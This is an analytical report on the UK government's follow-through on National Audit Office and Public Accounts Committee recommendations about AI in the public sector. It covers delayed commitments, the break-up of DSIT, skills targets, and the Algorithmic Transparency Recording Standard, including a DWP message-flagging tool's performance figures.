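# How the UK government responded to the National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee on AI in the public sector

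## What the auditors and MPs found, and how the government formally replied

Government bodies in the United Kingdom use artificial intelligence (AI) to extract information from documents, sort images, draft text and support officials' decisions. In March 2024, the National Audit Office (NAO), which is independent of ministers and audits central government for Parliament, reported on how well central government manages this. The Public Accounts Committee (PAC), a cross-party committee of the House of Commons that scrutinises public spending, followed with its own report in March 2025. They found unclear leadership, outdated computer systems, poor data, scarce skills, weak transparency and many pilots that had not become working services.

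The government accepted all 13 parts of the PAC's recommendations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led on digital government from July 2024 until the government broke up the department in July 2026, was responsible for most of the work. By that summer, the government had reported five parts as done and postponed five more. The last known position on the other three dates from December 2025.

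### How the scrutiny works

Scrutiny follows a set order, charted in the UK government's *Parliamentary scrutiny of public spending* (2015). The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the NAO, picks a subject. NAO staff study whether the public is getting value for money and publish their findings. The PAC then questions the responsible officials in public. According to Erskine May's *Committee of Public Accounts (Public Accounts Committee)*, part of the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, the Comptroller attends every meeting, and the witnesses are normally permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run departments. They appear as accounting officers, each personally answerable for their department's spending.

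After the hearing, the committee publishes its conclusions and recommendations. A Treasury minister replies by laying a Treasury Minute before Parliament, in which the government agrees or disagrees with each recommendation and sets target dates. Twice a year, the Treasury asks departments for progress updates and publishes them in its *Treasury minutes progress report*. Permanent secretaries also write to the committee between reports, often to explain why a target date has changed.

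If the government falls behind on a promise, the committee can embarrass it but cannot force it to act. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, the Conservative MP who chairs the PAC, said in *Select few*, a Civil Service World interview, that he can write to the department, call its officials back for another hearing, or bid for a debate in the Commons. None of these carries a penalty. He also said that the government had accepted 95% of the recommendations in the 68 reports published during his time as chair. Because the government accepts nearly every PAC recommendation, acceptance is weak evidence that anything will happen. The dates and later statuses are more informative.

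### The NAO's study of 2024

The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) drew on a survey that 87 government bodies answered in autumn 2023. These were departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that a department funds but does not run day to day. The survey covered machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, for tasks such as language processing, prediction and image recognition. It excluded simple rule-following automation, AI built into ordinary products such as spam filters, and individual staff's use of public AI tools on their own initiative.

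Of the bodies, 37% were using AI, typically in one or two ways each, with 74 uses in total. 70% were piloting or planning AI, with a median of four possible uses per body. About a quarter were doing neither. These figures describe government in the first year after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show how much it uses AI today.

These bodies had weak controls on AI. Only 21% had an AI strategy, and only 30% had risk and quality checks that explicitly covered AI. Of the 32 bodies using AI, 24 always or usually named someone accountable for each use, but only 15 always or usually identified AI uses at organisation level before deployment. In the other 17, a tool could plausibly be deployed without the leadership knowing.

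The auditors' main complaint was about the centre of government, where two departments shared responsibility. The Cabinet Office housed the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which set the government's digital direction, and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a small team of engineers that builds and tests AI tools. DSIT handled AI policy for the wider economy and also led on public sector innovation. In 2023 CDDO began work with DSIT and the Treasury on a strategy for AI in the public sector. By March 2024 they had a draft with four broad aims and some high-level activities. It also aimed for every central department to have a costed adoption plan by June. The draft had no implementation plan, funding or performance measures, and neither the Cabinet Office nor DSIT had overall responsibility for delivering it.

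An earlier effort had faltered in a similar way. The government's 2021 National AI Strategy aimed to make the public sector an exemplar of safe and ethical AI, but in March 2022 the government disbanded the cross-government group overseeing delivery and did not replace it with a new board until October 2023.

CDDO had also made an indicative estimate that machines could take over almost a third of civil service tasks, but it had not examined whether this was feasible or what it would cost. The NAO was right to point this out, because a productivity estimate can't justify spending until the costs are known.

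Most of the NAO's recommendations followed from these gaps. It asked the Cabinet Office for one feasible implementation plan, built from departments' own plans, with published measures of progress. It also asked for a review of the governance within a year, and a way for departments to pool what they learned so that good ideas could spread. It asked CDDO to keep working on data quality and on legacy systems (outdated computer systems that are hard or impossible to update, or that suppliers no longer support). It also asked CDDO to review the checks on AI, including spend controls (the central approval that departments need for larger digital projects), independent technical assurance for AI that government buys, and compliance with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the form on which public bodies publish what an algorithmic tool does and who oversees it.

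### The committee's report of 2025

The committee's work ended when Parliament was dissolved in May 2024 for the general election. The inquiry that led to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2024) opened on 31 October 2024, and MPs held their hearing on 30 January 2025. According to the House of Commons transcript, the witnesses included Sarah Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, and Catherine Little, her counterpart at the Cabinet Office. Earlier that month the government had merged CDDO and i.AI into an enlarged Government Digital Service (GDS) inside DSIT, so the question of ownership already looked different from the one the auditors had described.

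The committee published the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) on 26 March. It reached six conclusions:

1. Legacy systems and poor, badly shared data were putting AI adoption at risk, and 21 of the 72 highest-risk systems still had no money for repairs.
2. Slow progress on transparency and standards was jeopardising public trust.
3. Digital skills shortages persisted, and DSIT's planned reforms might fail as earlier ones had.
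4. DSIT had no systematic way of collecting the lessons of pilots, and few AI tools had spread at scale.
5. DSIT and the Cabinet Office had a long way to go in buying digital technology well, in a market where a few large companies were dominant.
6. The public sector needed strong leadership from DSIT to benefit from AI, and the MPs doubted that DSIT had enough leverage over everyone else.

The committee's evidence on skills was more recent than the NAO's survey and showed that in 2024 about half the roles advertised in civil service digital and data campaigns went unfilled. The committee still relied heavily on what government bodies had told the NAO in autumn 2023 for its evidence on pilots.

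Most of the recommendations called for an explanation rather than a result. DSIT had to set out its intentions publicly under the first and fifth conclusions, and write letters under the second and third. The Cabinet Office had only to "consider" placing a senior GDS officer in each department, so it could decline to do so and still comply. The clearest demands for something concrete were for a mechanism for sharing the lessons of pilots (4a) and a proper implementation plan beneath the promised digital and AI roadmap (6a).

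### Thirteen promises and their dates

In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), published that June, the government agreed to all 13 parts. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025) updated the position in December. Emran Mian, by then DSIT's permanent secretary, moved dates in two letters to the committee, the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2025), dated 18 November, and *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), dated 18 May. A further edition, HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes progress report* (2026), came out on 4 June 2026. The statuses below come from the December 2025 report and DSIT's letters up to July 2026, and "unknown" marks where those sources stop.

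| Part | Subject | First target | Revised dates | Latest status the government reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Prioritise and fund repair of the riskiest legacy systems | Winter 2025 | None | Implemented, October 2025 |
| 1b | Measure what legacy systems cost, and what inaction costs | January 2026 | June 2026, then autumn 2026 | Open in May 2026; since then unknown |
| 1c | Track repair money and act where progress is slow | January 2026 | May 2026, then autumn 2026 | Open in May 2026; since then unknown |
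| 1d | Tackle poor data and barriers to sharing it | October 2025 | None | Implemented, December 2025 |
| 2a | Report on ATRS compliance and gaps in transparency | January 2026 | None known | Open in December 2025; since then unknown |
| 2b | Explain spend controls for high-risk AI | October 2025 | None | Implemented, October 2025 |
| 3 | Explain how and when reforms will close the skills gap | March 2026 | None known | Complete, May 2026; further questions from the PAC in June |
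| 4a | Gather and share the lessons of pilots | May 2026 | None known | Open in December 2025; since then unknown |
| 4b | Identify AI products that can spread, and support them | May 2026 | None known | Open in December 2025; since then unknown |
| 5 | Set out a framework for buying AI | January 2026 | September 2026 | Open in May 2026; since then unknown |
| 6a | Put an implementation plan beneath the roadmap | October 2025 | None | Implemented, December 2025 |
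| 6b | Consider reporting AI progress in annual accounts; put digital leaders on boards | June 2026 | December 2026 | Open in May 2026; since then unknown |
| 6c | Consider a senior GDS officer in each department | June 2026 | December 2026 | Open in May 2026; since then unknown |

The government itself judged which recommendations were "implemented", and in several rows that judgement is generous. Recommendations 1d and 6a, for example, both depended on *A roadmap for modern digital government* (the Roadmap), the delivery plan for DSIT's digital reforms. HM Treasury marked both as implemented in December, although the entry for 1d still referred to the Roadmap as a future document in which DSIT "will set out details" of its work on data sharing. After the Roadmap came out, Sir Geoffrey wrote to Little in March 2026, under the heading *AI efficiencies* (House of Commons, 2026), that it was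 "short on detail" about how and by when its initiatives would produce the expected productivity gains. He asked her for an integrated implementation plan, which the NAO had requested from the Cabinet Office two years earlier. That request is hard to reconcile with the claim that the recommendation had already been implemented.

On 1a, the committee wanted DSIT to explain publicly how it would ensure funding for the riskiest systems. The December entry describes how DSIT and the Treasury assessed departments' bids in the 2025 spending review, and how GDS then worked with departments on their business plans. That process was probably useful, but the entry contains no sum of money and no count of systems funded, so Parliament could not use it to check the result. On 2b, HM Treasury reported the work on spend controls as finished while a new AI risk framework was still "due for publication shortly"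 and officials were still rewriting the related guidance.

A recommendation can be closed with little follow-up, as another letter from Mian shows. The letter, reported by the trade news site PublicTechnology, concerned an earlier PAC report on digital transformation. The committee had wanted digital responsibilities written into senior officials' letters of appointment. Mian described that recommendation as closed, and said GDS was not monitoring whether departments complied.

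#### Why the dates moved

The government's explanations for delay changed between the two letters. In November 2025, PublicTechnology reported, Mian said 1b was delayed because the work was large and complex, and DSIT needed longer to agree how to collect and analyse data on legacy systems. He gave a better reason for the delay to 1c, which was that GDS and the Treasury were making the tracking of repair money part of a wider effort to stop departments spending it on something else. Protecting the money is more useful than only tracking it, so a four-month delay seems reasonable.

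Both dates then slipped again. In his letter of 18 May 2026, Mian blamed the second delay to 1b on "the time required to put sufficient resource in place", which he said DSIT had now done. By that account, DSIT had accepted the January deadline without the resources to meet it. He described the change as a move from January to autumn, without mentioning in that sentence the June date he had given six months before. On 1c, he wrote that departments would report every six months on how they used the ringfenced money. Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* reports that GDS has since published a new approach to recording where central government uses legacy technology. Knowing where these systems are is necessary for working out the costs the committee asked for, but it does not provide them.

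Reorganisation accounts for much of the rest. Mian told the committee in May that the government's digital structures and strategic direction had changed considerably since its hearing. On procurement (part 5), he cited a reset of the government's new centre for digital buying and a restructuring of its main purchasing agency. The committee had also wanted the AI framework to fit a wider digital sourcing strategy on when government should build technology and when it should buy it. DSIT paused that strategy shortly before it was due at the end of March 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*. Mian reported one improvement, which was that an existing purchasing scheme for AI now gave access to 598 suppliers, about 85% of them small or medium-sized. This answers only part of the committee's worry about small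 firms, because the worry was about dominance and the number of firms allowed to compete does not show which ones win contracts.

Some promises were also less detailed in the second Treasury document than in the first. In June 2025 HM Treasury recorded an intention to give departments' chief digital and information officers a secondary reporting line to the Government Chief Digital Officer. This would have given central government some of the leverage the MPs thought it lacked. The December entry for the same recommendation omitted the reporting line.

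#### The skills recommendation

Recommendation 3 is the only one on which the committee visibly tested a claim of completion. It had asked for a letter explaining how and by when the government would close the skills gap. Mian sent the letter on 11 May 2026, published as the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), and reported the recommendation complete a week later. In the letter, he set a target for digital, data and cyber specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, up from roughly 5% now. He acknowledged that GDS sets standards and runs training programmes, but departments control their own hiring and pay, and headcount limits can stop them recruiting permanent digital staff even when they have the money.

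Sir Geoffrey wrote back in mid-June, in the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Chair to the Permanent Secretary* (2026). Mian (2026) replied on 14 July that GDS would deliver a workforce strategy by the third quarter of the 2026–27 financial year, pay reforms by the fourth, and apprenticeships and AI retraining courses throughout the year. He promised half-yearly reviews of each department, and publication of more detailed performance data once it was mature and consistent enough. He conceded that the government did "not have clear AI demand forecasts".

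That concession weakens the plan, because without an estimate of how many AI specialists departments need, nobody can say whether 10% would close the gap. Doubling the specialist workforce may well be the right ambition, but there is little sign of growth so far. Sir Geoffrey's March letter put the digital share of the civil service at 5.5% in April 2025, and Mian's figure fifteen months later was "approximately 5%". Mian wrote that the government would consider further action if progress proved insufficient.

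His reply was among the last that DSIT sent the committee before the department was broken up. DSIT's September deadline for the procurement framework and its autumn deadlines for costing legacy systems and tracking the repair money have since passed, and its two deadlines on digital leadership fall due this month.

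## Who is in charge, and what the plan is

Within days of winning the July 2024 election, Labour put DSIT in charge of both digital government and public sector AI, ending the split with the Cabinet Office that the NAO had criticised. The government moved GDS, CDDO and i.AI from the Cabinet Office to DSIT to "unite efforts in the digital transformation of public services under one department", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026). In January 2025 it merged all three with the Geospatial Commission, which worked on location data, to form the enlarged GDS, according to the UK government's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* page.

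DSIT alone was responsible for public sector AI for two years, until a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department in July 2026. He gave public sector AI to the Cabinet Office and GDS to the culture department. Those two departments now have to deliver plans that DSIT wrote.

### The Blueprint

Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, presented the Blueprint to Parliament in January 2025, together with a State of Digital Government Review that examined what was going wrong. In March a junior minister, Feryal Clark, told MPs in a letter that the main barriers were fragmentation, data silos and a shortage of skilled staff, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Parliamentary Under Secretary of State* (2025). The PAC listed much the same problems later that month.

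The Blueprint gave the new GDS a narrower but more strategic job. Civil Service World reported at the launch that GDS would "stop doing" things that others could do better, merge or retire overlapping guidance, and base its controls on performance data. The Blueprint also set five aims: easier lives, faster growth, firmer foundations, smarter organisations, and higher productivity and efficiency.

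Two of its promises relate directly to the MPs' doubt that DSIT had enough leverage over other departments. One was to put a digital leader on every public body's executive committee and a digital non-executive director on its board. Executive committees settle budgets and staffing, so a digital leader on one can object if colleagues want to divert money meant for replacing an old system. The other promise was to publish performance figures. When ministers launched the Roadmap a year later, they promised annual updates on milestones and on the Blueprint's outcome metrics, in a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2026).

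The promise on digital leaders has become softer. A summary of the letter DSIT sent the Public Accounts Committee in May 2026 describes it as a requirement on all public sector organisations by the end of the year. The UK government's *Elevating digital leadership*, the Roadmap's page on the subject, says central and local government "will be expected" to comply by December 2026. Civil Service World noted that this is an expectation, not a mandate. An organisation that ignores it faces no stated consequence, and GDS has already told the PAC that it does not monitor a similar promise about letters of appointment.

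### Testing the Roadmap

Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, launched the Roadmap in January 2026. It groups its commitments under services, AI, infrastructure, talent, funding and transparency. The government has two main ways of overseeing their delivery.

A public report comes out every quarter. GDS also holds a Digital Business Review with each department's permanent secretary every six months to go over the department's progress, its spending review metrics and its Roadmap commitments. In 2026, GDS began piloting a Digital Performance Framework, a common set of measures for all departments, to support these reviews. From August, departments were due to share yearly performance data with one another, and secretaries of state were to answer for the results in regular reviews. Civil Service World could not establish whether the data would also be made public. Mian chaired the top body, a Digital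 Executive Committee of senior digital officials from the departments.

The PAC had asked for an implementation plan with clear accountabilities, milestones and metrics. The Roadmap does best on milestones, and gives a target month for many of its commitments. The UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), which covers January to March, discloses that DSIT moved two pieces of work to the summer and dropped planned guidance on buying AI responsibly in favour of material on an online AI Knowledge Hub. But the report is arranged by theme and does not list which commitments had fallen due and whether they were met, so readers cannot work out what share the government had met. It also omits the government's digital sourcing strategy, which was due that March and was by then on hold.

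Accountability is weaker. The Roadmap's pages on digital leadership and specialist staff each give a GDS team's email address but name no official who is accountable for the result. Mian told the PAC that departments decide their own digital objectives and investments. The half-yearly reviews could provide some accountability, because a permanent secretary has to attend them. However, Mian promised in his letter to publish data from the performance framework once it was good enough, and made no such promise about the reviews.

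The government has barely any metrics for tracking its plan. In *How we'll track progress*, its only measure for easier lives is a plan to "explore a range of success indicators". It might measure progress towards smarter organisations by whether one in ten civil servants work in digital roles, or by "the adoption of AI across departments", but it doesn't define adoption. For productivity, it starts from a supposed £45 billion of potential savings and benefits across the public sector, and will first count the efficiencies that central departments have themselves identified. The first quarterly report postponed an initial set of metrics to the next report. In mid-July 2026, eighteen months after the Blueprint, Mian was still describing cross-government metrics as future work.

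The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which scrutinised DSIT's policies, reached a similar view on 3 June. It concluded that there was "no clear plan to translate this vision into a reality" and that overarching metrics would have significantly improved the Roadmap. The MPs thought there was still time to fix this, but warned that the whole programme might fail without "a detailed, measurable plan". They also called the £45 billion savings figure hype that damaged the government's credibility and demoralised civil servants. I think the missing plan matters more than the hype, though the two are connected, because it is easy to keep using a very large savings figure when nobody has to report against it.

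### The missing spending figures

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's most practical complaint was that nobody produces a regular, comparable breakdown of public sector spending on digital technology. The government estimates the total at more than £26 billion a year. Emily Middleton, a director general at DSIT, told the committee that there was "serious fragmentation" in the spending. Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State said that officials had mapped it in the past, found that this took a very long time, and decided not to repeat it every year.

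The committee wanted GDS to make every department and public body disclose its digital and data spending every year, using guidance written with the Treasury and the NAO. According to Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026), the committee also wanted 75% of digital spending to come from day-to-day budgets by the end of the spending review period, up from 43–46%. The reasoning is that a modern digital service needs a permanent team to keep improving it, whereas capital budgets suit projects that end. DSIT had accepted some of this argument. In September 2025 it began piloting three funding models, including staggered funding for live services and funding for a portfolio of work judged by its outcomes.

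The government's reply, due within two months, came in October, after DSIT no longer existed. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that the government said its financial systems did not allow it to publish annual figures. The government said it would consider how to improve this "over time".

This admission is serious for AI too, because without annual figures Parliament cannot tell whether spending on new AI tools leaves less for repairing the systems those tools depend on, or compare savings with costs. The UK government's *Changing how we fund digital work* says the Treasury expects to track departments' finance and performance data in near real time from October 2028. That would partly remedy the problem, but it is unclear whether anyone will be able to separate digital spending from the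 rest of the data.

### Finding the specialists

DSIT aimed to double the share of specialists in the civil service to 10% by 2030. The civil service employs roughly half a million people, so at its present size, meeting the target would require about 25,000 more specialists in four years.

The central training schemes are much smaller than that. TechTrack, an apprenticeship programme, is meant to reach 2,000 people by 2030. The UK government's *Digital, data and AI specialists* gives its September 2025 intake as 75. The AI Accelerator, a 12-week course that turns government data scientists into machine learning engineers, had trained 50 people by December 2025. Their new skills could be very useful, but they were already specialists, so retraining them does not bring the government closer to its 10% target. GDS has also added software engineering and data science to its graduate scheme,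 and in March 2026 it launched a programme for technologists returning after at least 18 months out of work. Another scheme, which offers free technology courses to all civil servants, attracted 10,000 learners in its first three months and produced 1,132 certifications. It may raise general competence but will not supply many engineers.

Most of the growth therefore has to come from departments hiring people, and pay is the obvious obstacle. Under a revised pay framework, approved for all departments in March 2025, they can offer more for scarce digital skills and are expected to cover the cost by spending less on outside suppliers. By May 2026, 36 organisations had adopted it. DSIT's modelling suggested that savings would reach £105.5 million a year if departments adopted the framework and replaced contractors with permanent staff. The scope for savings looks large, since the science committee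 found that contractors accounted for 40% of staffing costs and earned three times as much as civil servants.

Headcount limits get in the way, as Mian had acknowledged, and GDS cannot override departments' decisions on hiring or pay. In his May letter to the Public Accounts Committee (PAC), he listed changes that would help, including exemptions from headcount limits for early-career schemes and, where necessary, stronger mandates from the centre. I think he was right, because the Treasury and the Cabinet Office hold these powers. But when the PAC pressed him, he reported no exemption in his July reply.

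Laura Gilbert, who used to run i.AI, told the science committee that the people in charge of technical delivery were often career civil servants who had been "the director general of something else". From April 2026, the government was supposed to assess all newly appointed directors and directors general on digital and data skills. In July a spokesperson told Civil Service World that the approach was still in development.

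The answers to many of these questions now depend on the Digital Workforce 2030 Strategy. DSIT conceded that it had no clear forecast of demand for AI skills and said it would also use the strategy to plan their growth. The Roadmap gave a launch date of June 2026, which Mian moved to the third quarter of the financial year (October to December). There was no sign of the strategy by early December.

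### The break-up of DSIT

Burnham's government announced the reorganisation on 22 July 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Science and innovation policy went to an enlarged business department. For public sector AI, the important moves were these:

| Responsibility | March 2024 | July 2024 to July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital standards and shared services | Cabinet Office | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
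| AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office and DSIT | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| National AI strategy | DSIT | DSIT | Cabinet Office |

The government argued that technology should not have its own department because it is the foundation of every industry and public service. It moved AI adoption to the Cabinet Office because of the "urgency of delivering that transformation", and justified the new DCMS by "the inseparable nature of culture and technology". That is a fair reason to put online safety beside media policy, but it does not explain why a team that builds services for the whole of government should be in the culture department.

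A new AI Taskforce will direct the AI work from the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham created at the same time. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* cites the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce as a model because it had authority and "clear accountability to the Prime Minister". This is a plausible answer to the PAC's worry about leverage, since departments will find it harder to ignore a request from the prime minister's own office than one from DSIT.

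The lines of command are less clear than the model suggests. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attends Cabinet and leads the Taskforce, which reports both to him and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo. In August the government also appointed a director general, Ollie Ilott, to lead it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). These roles may fit together well in practice, but an official in another department could reasonably wonder who has the final say.

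#### What the critics said

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Heloise Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and DSIT had only just recovered from the last one. Gilbert, a member of the House of Lords, made the same point in Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled*, saying that staff affected by the earlier move had finally switched to new laptops that week. Gilbert also argued that GDS had built its authority by being near the centre of government, and that in DCMS it would have to rely on persuasion.

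Critics disagree about whether the Cabinet Office was a better home for the digital centre. The science committee had said in June that the centre should have been there all along, but thought it was too late to reverse the move. Trendall (2026), in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, reported the committee's finding that delays caused by the 2024 reorganisation had "hamstrung delivery" of the Blueprint. Dunlop pointed out that GDS had struggled to transform government from the Cabinet Office too. Both can be right, because being near the prime minister helps only if the prime minister, or someone with equal authority, is prepared to overrule other departments.

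I think the most damaging objection is that the new arrangement separates AI from the systems and data it depends on. Dunlop noted that the AI minister's responsibilities now span two departments, neither of which hosts GDS. *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (Civil Service World, 2026) made a similar case against splitting AI policy from digital and data policy. The PAC's first conclusion was that old systems and poor data were putting AI adoption at risk. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for adoption, while GDS works on the systems and data from a different department. The government has fixed the NAO's narrow complaint by formally putting one department in charge of public sector AI, but it has also brought back a division between two departments that looks much like the one the auditors criticised.

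#### Who holds the old promises

The Cabinet Office's announcement did not mention i.AI or the team that runs the ATRS. Both appear to have moved to DCMS as parts of GDS. Dunlop described i.AI as part of GDS when she wrote about the break-up, and Civil Service World had reported earlier that month that GDS was running the ATRS work. *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a Public Sector AI Adoption Unit that GDS set up that year. The unit's work overlaps with the Cabinet Office's new responsibility for adoption, and the announcement did not say what would happen to it.

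It is also unclear who answers to the PAC. Mian signed DSIT's promises as its permanent secretary. By then he was also the "de facto chief digital officer for government", according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). The science committee had recommended a Government Chief Digital Officer at permanent secretary rank, but the government did not engage with this in its October reply. Dame Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said the abolition of DSIT had "only highlighted concerns about who is responsible".

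One precedent suggests that the department that inherits an issue also answers for it. In September, the culture and business secretaries, Nandy and Reynolds (2026), replied jointly to questions that the science committee had sent to DSIT in July, because their departments had inherited the issues. If the same rule applies to the PAC's 13 recommendations, the permanent secretary at DCMS would answer for those on old systems, data, skills and the ATRS, and the permanent secretary at the Cabinet Office would answer for those on AI adoption. The recommendations on pilots could fall to either, because i.AI builds the tools in DCMS and the Cabinet Office is responsible for getting public bodies to use them.

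## Publishing records of algorithms and checking what is bought

The government's main answer to the PAC's concern about transparency is the ATRS, which it launched as a voluntary standard in November 2021 and made compulsory for central government in February 2024. GDS publishes the completed records on GOV.UK.

### Which tools need a record

The compulsory rules in the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) apply to all departments, and to arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public, such as HM Land Registry. Councils and police forces can publish records but don't have to. Police forces had submitted only two, according to DSIT's *Response* to a freedom of information request.

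A tool needs a record if it deals with the public directly or has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect people. This includes tools that only sort or score cases before an official decides. The rules cover statistical models as well as AI, and whether a tool needs a record depends on how a body uses it. For example, software that turns handwriting into text needs a record if it reads application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting more often than others', but not if it digitises an archive.

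A language model that summarises the public's responses to a consultation is also in scope, but a civil servant's occasional use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings is not. This distinction is reasonable for meetings but harder to enforce for other uses. An official who pasted a difficult case into Copilot and asked for a view might well be using it to influence a decision, and the department might never know that it should record the tool.

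The duty to publish a record begins when a tool reaches its pilot stage. Exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act, and officials apply them by imagining that someone has requested the full record. They publish the record if they would release it, removing or describing more generally any details they would black out. They publish nothing only if they would refuse to confirm that the tool exists.

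Common reasons for withholding details are national security, commercial confidentiality and the risk that people will learn to cheat a fraud check. The policy warns against using commercial confidentiality too broadly and tells public bodies to make their expectations clear when they invite bids. This is good advice, because a department has the most leverage over a supplier before signing a contract.

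### Who writes and clears it

The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), gives each department a single point of contact, who finds the tools that need records. Someone closer to each tool then collects information from the staff who use it, the data scientists and any supplier. Legal, data ethics and communications teams and senior leaders may have to clear the draft before it goes to the ATRS team for publication. Writing the record takes about three to five hours once the information has been collected.

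The form has two tiers. The first is a short description for the general public, and the second gives journalists, campaigners and other specialists details of the tool's ownership, role in decisions, technical design, data and risks.

The first step is the weakest because each body decides which of its own tools are in scope. The ATRS team offers advice and comments on drafts, but the guidance does not provide for an inspector to look for tools that a department has missed. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who led the rollout at GDS, acknowledged in the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* that teams' agreement in a meeting did not mean they would immediately submit records.

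### A record from the benefits system

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published one of the more informative records, *Urgent Journal Messages*, on 30 October 2025. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, write to their case managers through an online journal. The record describes a tool that scans about two million of these messages a month and flags in red any that may indicate a risk of harm.

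It searches each message for certain words and phrases, gives each one a weight, and uses the weights to estimate the probability that the message is urgent. If the result is above a set threshold, the message gets a flag. Staff used to add the flags by hand, which took more than 24 hours. The main fields of the record are these:

| Field | What DWP disclosed | What a reader still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
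| Owner | The "Service Owner" in Working Age Services | Who that is |
| Contact email | "N/A" | Whom to ask about the tool |
| Supplier | None | Nothing obvious |
| Alternatives | DWP considered large language models but does not use them | Why not |
| Human review | A case manager decides what to do and can add or remove flags | How often they correct the tool |
| Appeals | "N/A" | What a claimant can do about a missed message |
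| Performance | Precision 15.3%, recall 79.7% during 2024 | Whether it works less well for some groups |
| Impact assessments | DWP completed one on equality and one on data protection | What they found |
| Risks | Unusual spelling may cause errors | How often, and for whom |

The performance figures are the most useful part. Precision of 15.3% means that only about 15 of every 100 flagged messages are urgent. DWP notes that low precision is expected when urgent messages are rare, which is fair, since a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a missed message could do far more harm. But if most red flags are false, staff may start to take them less seriously. DWP gives the delay under the old process but not under the new one, so outsiders cannot check whether urgent messages now get a faster reply.

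Recall of 79.7% means the tool misses about one urgent message in five. In the data DWP used to build it, roughly one message in a hundred was urgent. If live messages had the same share, about 20,000 a month would be urgent and the tool would miss around 4,000. The record does not include the real share, but it is probably lower because DWP used only a sample of the non-urgent messages.

DWP also discloses that staff had flagged only messages containing particular key words, so some urgent messages count as non-urgent in the data. If DWP measured recall against the same flags, the tool may miss more than a fifth of urgent messages. Case managers still read and answer the messages it misses, though perhaps later.

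A specialist can learn a good deal from the record, and within days PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) had reported the tool to a wider audience. The standard's designers expected it to work roughly this way. According to the Open Government Partnership, their research found that people were unlikely to look for the records themselves but wanted experts to be able to scrutinise them. The record is less useful to claimants, since it doesn't indicate whether DWP tells them that software is scanning their messages.

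### Counting the records

There were 33 published records in January 2025, according to the PAC's report, and 59 by May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). In July, Clark (2025, *Public Sector*) told MPs that the total was over 70. It had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, published that month on the OECD's AI policy site. The highest count is 136 records from 73 public bodies, in Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated private analysis of the records on GOV.UK.

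In his November 2025 answer *Public Sector*, Ian Murray (2025), then a DSIT minister, put the total number of published records at "over 36", which doesn't match other official figures. GDS had said in May that it had published 36 records in the previous few months, 26 from central government and ten from councils and devolved administrations, so he may have been given that number by mistake. The error is small but worrying, because the answer was about transparency.

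The number of records has clearly grown, but measuring departments' compliance also requires knowing how many tools need one. If 250 tools do, for example, the 125 records would cover at most half of them. Some of the 125 also come from bodies that published voluntarily, so those should not count towards compliance. Murray (2026) said in *Government Departments* in February that no single mechanism counted every AI tool in use across government. The NAO's count of 74 AI uses in autumn 2023 cannot be used instead, because it is old and based on a different definition.

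The government nevertheless says it met its target for the end of 2025. The target, which HM Treasury set out that June, covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025 and excluded those of arm's-length bodies. A department could therefore meet it without publishing a record for a tool that it had started using in April or had failed to identify by March. Neither the Treasury's document nor the Roadmap gives the number of tools on the March list.

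The target was a sensible first stage, but the UK government went too far in the Roadmap when it said that meeting the target "gives us a full picture" of algorithms in central government services. Arm's-length bodies, such as HM Prison and Probation Service and HM Land Registry, run some of those services. A better test would be a yearly table showing how many tools each body had identified, how many it had exempted and how many records it had published. That would also give the PAC the update it had asked for on departments' compliance.

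#### Did the records build trust?

GDS planned to evaluate whether the records were increasing public trust, and the Roadmap lists this evaluation as done in March 2026. According to the UK government, GDS "analysed published records" and gained insights for future work, but the Roadmap entry gives no findings.

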